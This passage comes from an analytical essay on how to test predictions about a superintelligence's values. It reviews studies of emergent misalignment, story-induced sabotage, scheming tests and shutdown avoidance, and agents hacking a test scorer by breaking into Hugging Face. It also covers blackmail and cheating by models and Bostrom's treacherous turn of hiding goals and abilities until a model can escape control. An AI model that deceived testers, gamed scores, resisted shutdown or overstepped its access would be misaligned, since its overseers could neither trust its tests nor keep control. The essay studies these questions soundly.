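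The size of the effect depends on the questions, the model and the training data. A Japanese summary by Nature Asia reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. On a longer list of questions fixed in advance, the figure was 6%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models, and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used risky financial material instead of code.

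| Model | Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | About 20% on 8 selected questions (0% before) |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance |
| Twelve open models | Insecure code | A consistent effect in only two, both with over 200 billion parameters |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Risky financial data | 40.7% (0% before) |

The models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* learned the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually prevented the misalignment. Larger models became more severely misaligned, but with other data a model doesn't have to be large to show the effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how Turner and colleagues produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations.

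There are two main explanations for why the misbehaviour spreads. One is that the model treats the examples as evidence about what sort of author it is meant to be, and then writes like that author everywhere. The other is that the parameter changes that improve the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested both explanations on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and traced the broad misalignment to internal features connected with personas that existed before the fine-tuning. That supports the first explanation, though the evidence comes from only one model.

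These results bear on the argument about genomes because training an AI to write bad code changed a general trait. If gradient descent filled an AI with thousands of separate patterns, that training should have produced bad code and little else. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Soligo and colleagues' finding that changing the whole persona is the easier solution for the model. So, at least in models that have learned from human writing, gradient descent seems to favor general traits to some extent, as Yudkowsky and Soares say natural selection does.

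If bad behaviours come together in an AI, good ones may too, so training it to be good in one respect might improve it in others. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the evidence for this a minor positive update, but they doubt that such training would make a superintelligence safe. The AI's learned idea of "good" may match real goodness only roughly, for example by giving too much weight to social consensus. The AI could also have a concept of goodness without being driven by it.

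The experiment supports their second doubt. If 6,000 examples of bad code can turn a model into a would-be tyrant, its good behavior was not very firmly established. But some of the original character remained. In the Llama experiment, researchers steered the misaligned model along the internal direction associated with honesty in the original model. Its rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, and it scored higher for honesty than the original model had.

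The hopeful reading applies to a superintelligence only if its behaviour still depends on a character learned from human writing, even after long training to succeed at difficult tasks. That training might build drives that don't belong to any character. It might also spread bad behaviour. Ordinary training can accidentally reinforce reward hacks, which are ways to get the reward without doing the job, and researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training models on such hacks.

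There are other reasons to be cautious about the percentages. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also cites Minder and colleagues, who argue that training only on narrow data is unrealistic and that researchers should mix in harmless examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with the same overall rate can be misaligned in entirely different ways. For example, one might praise dictators while the other lies about its work. We couldn't tell from the rate alone which model we had, and more power would make them dangerous in different ways.

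### What models pick up from stories

The experiments in *Story Imprinting* are stranger, because the training examples contain nothing about how an AI should behave. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for and giving advice. In 100 of them, or 1.7%, the person asking insulted the adviser, who then slipped harmful suggestions into friendly advice. The rest were benign.

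Another AI, playing the user, then chatted with the fine-tuned model about subjects that weren't in the stories, such as a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping. The model never gave harmful advice while the user stayed polite. When the user became rude, it gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on benign stories. Kimi-K2.6, another language model, followed the same pattern, but its rates were well above zero even without the sabotage stories. The researchers read some of those transcripts and found that the model took back safe advice because it treated the insult as a rejection, which looks more like eagerness to please than malice.

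Preferences spread as well. In another set of stories, the adviser gave good advice about spreadsheets and no character stated a preference, but the narrator's descriptions of body language hinted at pleasure or distaste. Kimi-K2.6 then had to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories that hinted at pleasure, 43% after neutral ones and 16% after stories that hinted at distaste.

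The researchers also checked which characters had the most influence. In their stories, advisers who were told not to do something talked about bees if they were helpful and crows if they were dismissive. After training on both, Kimi-K2.6 copied the helpful advisers in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive ones in about 10%. GPT-4.1 had not been trained to think of itself as a graduate of an elite university, but in a separate test it picked up a habit from characters with links to such universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for otherwise identical characters with links to less prestigious ones.

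These results show that an AI can take on the traits of people it resembles, not only the values its developers reward. That partly supports each side. The traits were human and came from the training data, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But a developer who read those 6,000 stories might not have guessed that the model would learn to sabotage rude users, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares would predict.

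The findings also complicate the Persona Selection Model. According to this theory, a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and fine-tuning then selects one to be the assistant by giving the model evidence about which character that is. But a story about two humans isn't direct evidence about the assistant, and the model is unlikely to have already learned a character who talks about bees when told not to do something. The researchers suggest that the model instead carries over a pattern from one situation to another when its internal states in the two are similar enough.

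The stories were artificial, and real training would dilute them with other text. Simple habits survived some dilution, but the effect was much weaker in one test with a mixture closer to ordinary training material. Applying the result to a superintelligence requires assuming that it would still have an assistant-like character that stories could influence, and that such small influences would survive everything that came after them.

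### Settled preferences or a mess?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues looked for the beginnings of values in language models. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices fitted a single scale, as a consistent person's would. Larger models' choices fitted better. Some of the scales were disturbing; for example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

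This separates models with consistent preferences from models that answer more or less at random. It doesn't show that the preferences guide what a model does when nobody is asking it to choose, or that they last. *Story Imprinting* shows that a model's forced choices can change a great deal while its expressed opinions hardly change. When GPT-4.1 had to choose between charities that help people alive today and charities that protect future generations, it chose the future-focused one 16.3% of the time. Researchers then fine-tuned it on stories in which characters argued for both positions, with no link between a character's position and university. The figure rose to 69.2%, but the share of future-focused answers to open questions on the same subject only rose from 25.2% to 27.5%.

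*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) measures how consistently AI models fail. A model that makes the same mistake on every attempt at a task might be pursuing the wrong goal, while one that fails differently each time is probably blundering. The paper divides each model's error into bias, the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance, the part that changes, and defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but larger models were more incoherent in several of them.

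The two studies are compatible, because a model can give consistent answers to short questions and still lose its way during a long task. For a superintelligence, the crucial question is which tasks would be long or difficult for it. If taking over the world were at the edge of its abilities, we might expect it to blunder. If it found this easy, we would have less reason for comfort, because the study concerns models' errors and such an AI might make few.

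In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that present models don't seem to steer towards the same outcomes in every context. Some versions of Anthropic's Claude reportedly resist attempts to make them harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence that Claude cares about avoiding harm, because an AI that cared about some imperfect substitute for harmlessness would resist too. They are right, and an optimist who cites the resistance needs a case in which an AI that cared about avoiding harm would behave differently from one that cared about the substitute.

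### Lessons from the chimpanzees

Some of the most alarming evidence comes from tests for scheming. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers thought they were close to a breakthrough. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped for the same result, recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, counted what Nim did, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated requests for an orange.

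Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, see similar mistakes in research on scheming. People often repeat the story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and deceived him into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but they less often mention that the researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In one study of whether models deliberately underperform on tests, the researchers had told the models to underperform, so the result may show only that models follow instructions. In another study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program, but the study's definition of hacking also included unexpected moves, which might have been bad moves.

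They also propose a useful control for some experiments in which researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes avoids shutdown. In the control, researchers would tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another dessert is better. If the model wavers just as much, the shutdown experiments may have shown only what models do with conflicting instructions.

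Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they admit that the comparison with chimpanzees breaks down because AI abilities are growing fast. They praise the work on emergent misalignment for carefully testing when the behaviour generalises. Their standards should apply to evidence of good behaviour too. A touching conversation with a chatbot is also an anecdote, and the person who reports it has usually prompted the model as much as Nim's trainers prompted him.

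### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported in August that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

This wasn't an imaginary company in a prompt, so the objection about contrived stories has less force. If METR is right, the agents did real harm without apparent malice or a wish to rule anyone. That counts against the idea that an AI would attack us only if it hated us or wanted power for its own sake. The case also fits the worry that training can't easily separate doing a task well from scoring well on it.

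It leaves open two explanations, and the difference would matter a great deal in a superintelligence. The agents may have wanted a high score for its own sake, or they may have wanted to complete their task and studied the scorer to find out what that meant. A far more capable AI that wanted a high score for its own sake might seize control of whatever produced its scores and defend it against everyone. If it wanted to complete its task, it might stop when the task was done, though it could do a lot of damage before then. Researchers could test which explanation is right by offering agents a way to raise their score that plainly ruins the task. The lesson applies to future AIs only if developers still train them on scored tasks, which seems likely while current methods last.

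### Alien drives or human ones?

Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour that they think reveal alien drives:

- an early version of Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and tried to write self-spreading malware;
- several models chose to let a person die in a fictional scenario so as to avoid an update;
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks;
- Grok called itself "MechaHitler";
- ChatGPT became wildly flattering after an update;
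- chatbots encouraged users' delusions.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They conclude that the list is better evidence that AI systems have human drives than that they have alien ones, and they add that such behaviour is rare.

They are right that the behaviour looks human, but a model that learned from human writing would probably misbehave in human-looking ways whatever was driving it. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than…*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the important question is which mechanisms produce an AI's nice behaviour, and what those mechanisms would pursue in a superintelligence. The same question applies to its nasty behaviour, and the six cases don't provide an answer. The version of Opus 4 that Anthropic released took such extreme actions only rarely,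 and usually in tests that ruled out ethical ways of reaching its goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares give better examples elsewhere on the same page. Two models left to talk to each other can drift into gibberish. In the game Minecraft, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled players into a small box to "protect" them. Strange strings of text can make models abandon their rules. Barnett and colleagues dismiss the example of strange strings because nobody needs to expose a superintelligence to inputs chosen by an attacker. They may be right about that, but Claude built the box without an attacker telling it to, and a superintelligence would probably meet or create strange situations without an attacker's help.

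A better test would put models in unfamiliar situations where we know how people react but the training data doesn't describe those reactions. If the models made mistakes similar to people's, that would be evidence that they have human-like drives. The experiments with stories are a step toward such a test, because the models took on the habits of human characters and applied them to new subjects.

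Even a clear answer would settle less than either side suggests. Barnett and colleagues argue that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to think, then so would superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. But people vary, and an AI with the ordinary human range of motives might have some that nobody would trust in a being that powerful.

Alien motives don't guarantee disaster either. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith says they would be a problem in an AI that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can, but so would human motives with small flaws. He thinks developers should aim instead for AIs that follow instructions in safe ways, which would leave more room for error. An AI with very strange motives might still reliably refuse to do harm. It matters more whether training can produce that refusal, and make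 it hold in situations the AI has never encountered, than whether the AI's other motives resemble ours.

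## Ask what could show the prediction wrong

Predictions about a superintelligence's values are hard to check. There is no superintelligence to examine, and the decisive event might happen only once, so forecasters couldn't build up a track record as weather forecasters do. Tests might also fail to distinguish an AI that reliably refused to do harm from one that was waiting for a better opportunity to do it.

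Even the arrival of a superintelligence might not show which forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that the first superintelligence will be a disaster, and another gives 10%. If there is no disaster, the second forecaster looks better, because she gave that result a 90% chance and the first gave it only 10%. But things with a 10% chance happen fairly often, and there would be no second trial. If there is a disaster, there may be nobody left to compare the forecasts. Any useful check therefore has to rely on something people can observe beforehand.

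### The treacherous turn

The obvious check is to test an AI before releasing it. Developers could keep it in a sealed simulation of the real world, confront it with a great many situations, and let it out only if it behaved well in all of them. Bostrom's reply, in *Superintelligence*, is that the AI might be preparing a treacherous turn. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The AI has goals that conflict with ours.
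2. It understands that people are testing it, and that they will confine or change it if they discover those goals.
3. It works out that it will achieve more by behaving well until people can no longer stop it.
4. It passes every test.

*Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) collects Bostrom's other versions of the idea. The AI might hide its abilities by failing the harder tests on purpose. It might disguise its thoughts, expecting programmers to inspect its inner workings. It might even misbehave so that they would destroy it, if it calculated that they would then build a successor with similar goals. Bostrom allows for a period in which the AI has thought of deceiving people but hasn't yet covered its tracks. He calls this the moment of "the conception of deception" and thinks it might be very short.

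### A comparison with sceptical theism

Sceptical theists give this kind of reply to an old argument against God's existence, that a good and all-powerful being wouldn't allow pointless suffering. The philosopher William Rowe gave the example of a deer that suffers unseen in a forest fire. He argued that because its suffering doesn't seem to serve any greater good, it probably doesn't. Sceptical theists answer that people know only some of the goods and evils there are, and have no reason to think the ones they know are representative. They conclude that God might have a reason for the deer's suffering that people couldn't grasp.

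Danaher argues that Bostrom reasons the same way. In both cases, a critic cites an observation as evidence about a far more intelligent being, and a believer replies that the being could have purposes the observation doesn't reveal. For example, God may have a reason for suffering that seems pointless, and an AI may seem friendly without being so.

The move creates problems for theists. Suppose someone walking in the woods finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. Almost anyone would help, but a person who thinks that any suffering might serve a hidden good can't rule out that helping would prevent that good. Another critic, Lovering, says that sceptical theism also undermines every argument *for* God, since they all depend on some claim about what God would do.

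Danaher thinks the treacherous turn has similar costs, though only for our dealings with AI. If an AI can hide its abilities as well as its goals, a dangerous one might already exist. He asks whether Google's self-driving car, or IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, could be biding its time. This leads him to a dilemma:

- **The suspicion is absurd.** In that case Bostrom should drop or revise the idea that leads to it, and careful testing becomes respectable again. Danaher compares the treacherous turn to David Hume's argument that past sunrises don't allow us to infer that the sun will rise tomorrow. The logic is good, and everyone rightly ignores it in daily life.
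- **The suspicion is reasonable.** In that case we should be far more worried than Bostrom is. We should stop all AI research now and hope that no existing system has already crossed the line. Even great benefits from AI wouldn't reassure us, because they might be part of a longer plan.

He doesn't choose between them, but he mentions a reason to think the second is stronger for AI than for God. If God made everything, everything we see is some evidence of what God intends, whereas we would know an AI mainly from its behaviour in an artificial test. He concludes that people in this debate need to settle how plausible a scenario has to be before anyone should act on it.

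The comparison with Hume is unfair to Bostrom. Hume's doubt applies equally to every regularity, including the sunrise, but the treacherous turn gives a specific reason to distrust an AI's good behaviour in a test, because a misaligned AI would gain by passing. An auditor who announces her visits in advance can doubt what she finds for the same reason, without being a philosophical sceptic.

That reason applies only if the AI has goals that conflict with ours, understands its situation, plans far ahead and keeps up the deception. Watson met none of these conditions, and its engineers knew enough about how it worked to say so. Someone can therefore take the treacherous turn seriously in a very capable AI without suspecting Watson, which avoids both halves of the dilemma. But they then have to say which systems meet the conditions and how anyone could tell.

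Lovering's objection does apply to some arguments about AI. Danaher quotes Kevin Warwick asking how anyone could understand a machine that is "thinking in dimensions you can't conceive of". Someone who relies on this claim can't also predict confidently that the machine will seize our resources or look after us. Bostrom doesn't have to rely on it, because anybody can understand a plan to pretend to be friendly.

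### How much a passed test shows

It is more useful to ask how much evidence good behaviour provides than whether it provides any. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. For a passed test,

odds of alignment afterwards = odds beforehand × P(pass, if aligned) / P(pass, if misaligned).

Suppose you begin with even odds that an AI is aligned, and an aligned AI would pass the test 99% of the time. If a misaligned AI would pass 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and a pass raises your probability that the AI is aligned from 0.50 to only 0.51. If a misaligned AI would pass just 30% of the time, the ratio is 3.3 and the probability rises to 0.77. These numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement about testing is about how often a misaligned AI would pass.

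| Chance that a misaligned AI passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief in alignment after a pass | Belief in alignment after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| 95% | 1.04 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, developers would learn almost nothing from a pass but a great deal from a fail. So they may have good reason to run a test even if they expect a pass to be uninformative.

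Running the test again may not help. If repeated runs of the test in the middle row gave independent results, a hundred passes in a row would raise belief in alignment to 0.98. But a misaligned AI that recognises one test and pretends to be aligned will probably do the same in the next. If the same AIs pass every time, passes after the first add no evidence, and belief stays at 0.51. Companies that report thousands of successful tests should therefore explain why an AI that could fool one of them couldn't fool the rest.

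The arithmetic also means that if failing a test would lower your belief that an AI is aligned, passing it must raise that belief, even if only slightly. People often break this rule by saying that a fail shows how dangerous the AI is and a pass shows how well it hides, which counts every possible result in favour of the same conclusion. Optimists do this too when they treat each pass as proof of safety and each fail as a bug that the developers have now fixed.

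### What should happen before the turn

The most important number in the table is the chance that a misaligned AI would pass, and it depends on how capable the AI is. An AI too simple to understand that it is being tested can't deliberately cheat. So anyone who uses the treacherous turn to dismiss good behaviour has to say roughly when an AI could conceal its misalignment, and what people would see before then.

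Small children lie badly before they lie well, and AIs might do the same. The moment Bostrom describes, when an AI first thinks of concealment, could be very short in one AI, but companies train a long series of AIs, so there would be many such moments. Concealment would arrive without warning only if every AI that tried it succeeded, including the first.

Barnett and colleagues use a similar point against the claim that humanity gets only one try. They observe that a wide range lies between having no power and being able to take over the world, and that Microsoft is somewhere in the middle. Nobody could easily switch Microsoft off, but it couldn't wipe out humanity either. If AIs pass through the same range, some will resist control and fail, and developers will be able to learn from those failures.

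Yudkowsky and Soares answer this with a story about dragons. If people enslaved baby dragons, it wouldn't much matter how slowly the dragons grew, because the adults would one day join together and kill their owners. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. That reply is a little hasty, since the story is only meant to show that slow growth doesn't guarantee safety. As with Kraus's objection about a sudden jump, the answer depends on whether the dragons would hide their intentions. We would learn a great deal if a half-grown dragon tried to burn its keeper and missed, but a clever dragon would wait until it was strong enough to succeed.

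We can ask anyone who expects a treacherous turn whether there will be a period when AIs are capable enough to try deceiving their developers but not yet good at it. If so, we should see bungled attempts during that period, and a long stretch without any would count against the prediction. If not, we need a reason why AIs would succeed as soon as they start trying.

Bungled attempts at deception would be hard to interpret. Current models have already deceived people in some experiments, though critics say that researchers prompted much of it. And if developers train an AI whenever they catch it lying, they may teach it either to be honest or to lie more skilfully, and they would catch fewer lies in both cases.

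Researchers could measure how often a model with a secret goal passes their tests. They could train some models to have a secret goal and conceal it, mix them with ordinary models, and ask testers who don't know which is which to sort them. If the testers cleared 95 of every 100 models with a secret goal, a new model passing the same tests would be weak evidence that it had no such goal. If they cleared only 30, a pass would be better evidence. The estimate would be imperfect, because a model that developed its own reasons to hide a goal might hide it differently, and a superintelligence would probably hide it better. But it would replace an invented number with a measured one, and researchers could repeat the experiment with each generation of models to see whether testers could still detect secret goals.

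### Is the alarming prediction unfalsifiable?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count decisively against it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory should make predictions about weaker systems as well as superintelligences, because otherwise nobody can test it in time. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing unfriendly superintelligence.

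Barnett and colleagues add that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training data, and hardly ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They say Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make such capable systems act friendly, and then said their theory had fit the evidence all along. Barnett and colleagues call this closer to theology than to science, a comparison Danaher makes much more sympathetically.

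The lack of chatbot plots is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory than their critics suggest. A chatbot that wanted to kill everyone in 2025 couldn't have done it and had nothing to gain by trying, so both sides would expect few plots or none. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. For the same reason, the lack of plots doesn't support the theory either. But Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the misbehaviour of present chatbots as just what their theory predicts, so they must accept that good behaviour by present chatbots counts against it to some extent.

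When Barnett and colleagues' essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because the behaviour in question may not appear until AIs are very capable. The reader added that when researchers do produce the behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. This is a fair criticism of anyone who rejects the theory for lack of experiments and then rejects the experiments too. But logic shows only what follows from the premises, and some of the premises here are claims about what training does to neural networks, so those claims need to be tested.

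Another possible reply is that a claim can be hard to check and still be true, which is correct but applies equally to the opposite claim. Barnett and colleagues think developers can keep making AI safer by releasing it, finding problems and fixing them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They also think the most plausible future risks are the ones with direct precedents in existing systems. Nobody has tested either idea on a superintelligence. If we rejected every prediction that nobody can test directly, we would have to reject these too, and we would have no basis for saying that a superintelligence would probably be safe.

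The objection that a prediction can't be tested is strongest against confident claims. Someone who says disaster is almost certain, or almost impossible, claims to know a great deal about how AI systems work. That knowledge should yield predictions about systems we can already study.

A theory of where AI is heading should predict something about how it gets there, even if it can't predict most of the steps. Defenders sometimes answer that the outcome can be easier to predict than the steps, just as it is easier to predict that Kasparov will win a chess game than to predict his moves. But someone who expects Kasparov to win also expects his position to improve during the game.

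### Testing a theory on its other consequences

In 1705 the astronomer Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return in about 1758. Nobody could check this for half a century, but it was still reasonable to take him seriously, because he relied on Newton's theory of gravity, which had already explained the motion of the planets and the tides. People can test a theory about superintelligence in the same way, by checking what else it implies.

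*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives a modest example. Its author had argued that training an AI purely to predict would produce a predictor and not an agent. Companies then built much larger models, and the author thinks the argument has held up well, so he or she lowered the probability of one kind of danger from 5–10% to 1–5%, while allowing that the pattern might not continue. The update could be this precise because the author had given this danger its own probability. The author never thought it accounted for most of the difficulty, so the main worry remains.

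A successful prediction supports a theory less if the rival theory predicted the same thing. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay recalled somebody praising MIRI for foreseeing how modern AIs would misbehave, and objected that researchers knew about such misbehaviour years before MIRI existed. In a 1998 paper, researchers trained an AI to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but didn't punish it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Anyone familiar with that field, including people who weren't worried about extinction, would have expected later AIs to exploit badly designed rewards.

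### Did MIRI expect AIs to misunderstand us?

People at MIRI used to illustrate the danger of AI with wishes that went wrong. Yudkowsky wrote about asking a magical device to get your mother out of a burning building, without saying that you wanted her alive and unhurt. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He said the scene was "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

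Unlike the broom, GPT-4 usually does what people mean, and it gives sensible answers when they ask whether an outcome would be good. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI somewhat more optimistic. He distinguished making an AI care about human values from specifying them, which means producing an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. He quoted passages to show that MIRI had expected both problems to be hard. He argued that GPT-4 was close to solving the specification problem, because anyone could ask it to rate an outcome and read the answer. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about the outcomes it rated.

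Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting human judgements. He said the complexity of human values matters because something very complicated has to get into the AI's preferences, not just its predictions. Barnett answered that he had said nothing to the contrary and had warned readers against exactly this misreading.

Another commenter restated the disagreement in terms Barnett accepted. MIRI thought human values were a small target, which developers wouldn't hit by chance. Barnett thought a developer could now describe the target very briefly, by telling the AI to ask GPT what is good. A critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as brief and wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. Others replied that a stranger would be slow and wouldn't know the context, whereas a language model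 inside the AI could follow its reasoning as it went along.

MIRI did get the timing wrong. Rob Bensinger, one of the three people Barnett was addressing, had said that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AIs to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and that this changed some of their models. Barnett also found a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". By 2023, AIs understood English sentences very well but were far from controlling the Earth's destiny.

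Likelihood ratios help to separate the question of when AIs would grasp human concepts from the question of whether a superintelligence would care about human values. GPT-4's sensible answers were improbable if AIs would grasp human concepts only on the brink of superintelligence, and much more probable if they would grasp them early, so the answers are strong evidence for early understanding. They are only weak evidence about caring, because an AI trained to imitate human writing would probably give sensible answers whether or not a superintelligence would care about human values.

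If an AI that understands us early can help make a later one safe, the mistake about timing is a stronger reason to fear disaster less. One commenter suggested that it could help, for instance if developers made AIs reason in plain English. A defender of MIRI agreed that this might help a little but denied that it solved a major part of the problem. Barnett has the stronger historical argument, because the old examples did suggest that getting an AI to do what we mean would be hard. That doesn't show that the present arguments are wrong, and he says himself that they matter far more than what MIRI believed ten years earlier.

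The dispute was hard to settle because nobody at MIRI had written down in 2010 what they would conclude if AIs mastered English long before they became dangerous.

### How to write a prediction that could fail

Much of this trouble is avoidable. A forecaster who wants others to be able to check a theory about a superintelligence's values can do the following:

1. **Name the systems and the date.** "Future AIs" never runs out. "The leading models of 2028" does.
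2. **Describe what people will observe**, in words that let an opponent agree on whether it has happened.
3. **Give a probability, and ask what a rival would say.** If the rival gives the same one, the result can't help to decide between the two theories.
4. **Say in advance how much each result would change your mind** about superintelligence. "Not at all" is an acceptable answer, but then you can't cite the result as support if it goes your way.
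5. **Say where the test stops working.** If you think AIs above some level of ability will hide their goals, describe that level so that people can tell when models reach it.

Vague claims on either side can usually be turned into something more useful. The figures below are only illustrations.

| Vague claim | A version that could fail |
|---|---|
| Training gives AIs strange drives. | Offer the leading agents of 2028 an easy way to raise their score that plainly ruins the task. At least 20% will take it, in kinds of task where developers haven't trained them not to cheat. |
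| AIs are becoming safer as they improve. | In the same test, fewer than 1% will take it, and the share will be lower than for the models of 2027. |
| A misaligned AI would hide its goals. | By 2028, testers will clear more than half of the models that researchers have trained to hide a goal. |

The first two rows conflict, so at least one of the forecasters would be wrong. Either result would show which theory of training led to the better prediction, but it wouldn't prove what a superintelligence would want. People could then give that theory somewhat more weight when applying it to systems nobody has built.

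Betting can make people more careful about such predictions, but bets on the final outcome work badly. Two readers of Barnett and colleagues' essay tried to arrange one. One expected AI to transform or end the world within about a decade and saw no point in winning money afterwards, so the other, a sceptic, would have to pay first and get a larger sum back in 2035. The sceptic calculated that he would need 2.56 times his stake. Investing the money would have multiplied it by about 1.92, and he divided that by 0.75 because he saw a 25% chance that the other reader wouldn't pay. He put the chance of human extinction this century far below 1%, so the price of the bet depended much more on whether he trusted a stranger than on what either of them thought about AI.

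A bet on something people will observe sooner avoids this problem. In 2023 Barnett offered to bet that AIs would soon be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people can. He and anyone who accepted would still have had to agree on a test, but whoever won could have collected the money.

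## Combine the premises and find the weakest

Tests on nearer-term AI systems can help us judge a single premise, such as whether training gives AIs strange drives. But an argument about a superintelligence usually needs several premises to all be true. If each one sounds plausible, it is easy to accept the conclusion without noticing how much the doubts about them add up.

### The rules for a chain

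The probability that all of an argument's premises are true can't be higher than the probability of its least likely premise. If there is a 30% chance that a superintelligence would act on the moral truths it knew, there is at most a 30% chance that it would both discover those truths and act on them.

To get the exact value, multiply together the probability of each premise given the ones before it:

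P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B, if A) × P(C, if A and B)

Often people give only a separate probability for each premise, without saying how the premises affect one another. The probability that all *n* premises are true then lies within a range:

sum of the probabilities − (*n* − 1) ≤ P(all true) ≤ smallest probability

If the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero.

Suppose an argument has five premises, each with a 0.9 probability of being true. If the premises are independent, meaning that learning whether some are true doesn't change the probability of the others, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Without independence, that probability can be as low as 0.5, if no two premises are ever false together and their 0.1 chances of being false add up, or as high as 0.9, if all five are false in exactly the same circumstances.

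| Premises | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| Four at 0.9, one at 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| Four at 0.99, one at 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.3 |
| Four at 0.9, one at 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.6 |

If the premises are independent, one weak premise at 0.3 lowers the probability that all five are true from 0.59 to 0.20. Making the four strong premises nearly certain would raise that probability only to 0.29, and complete certainty about them would bring it to 0.3. Strengthening the weak premise from 0.3 to 0.6 would help more, bringing the result to about 0.39.

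The philosopher John Pollock proposed a simpler rule for reasoning that falls short of proof. His weakest-link principle treats a conclusion as being as well supported as the weakest link in the argument for it. Pollock didn't think of this support as a probability. Treating it as one would overrate long arguments, because five premises at 0.9 each would support their conclusion as well as a single premise at 0.9 would. But under both his rule and the probability rules, the weakest link is the first thing to check.

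When each premise in an argument depends on the earlier ones, the weakest is the one least likely to be true if the earlier ones are true. "The AI defeats humanity" sounds improbable partly because it presupposes that someone has built a very powerful, misaligned AI. A critic who calls it the weakest premise for that reason counts the doubts about the earlier premises twice.

### A weak premise can have a true conclusion

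Suppose someone argues that a superintelligence would spare us because it would discover that killing us is wrong. With illustrative numbers, the chain might look like this:

- There are objective moral truths (0.5).
- If so, a superintelligence would discover them (0.9).
- They forbid harming us (0.8).
- Knowing this, it would comply (0.3).

The product is about 0.11. That doesn't mean there is an 89% chance that it would harm us, because it might spare us for some other reason, such as good training. If the premises guarantee the conclusion, then

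P(conclusion) = P(all premises true) + P(some premise false) × P(conclusion, if some premise is false).

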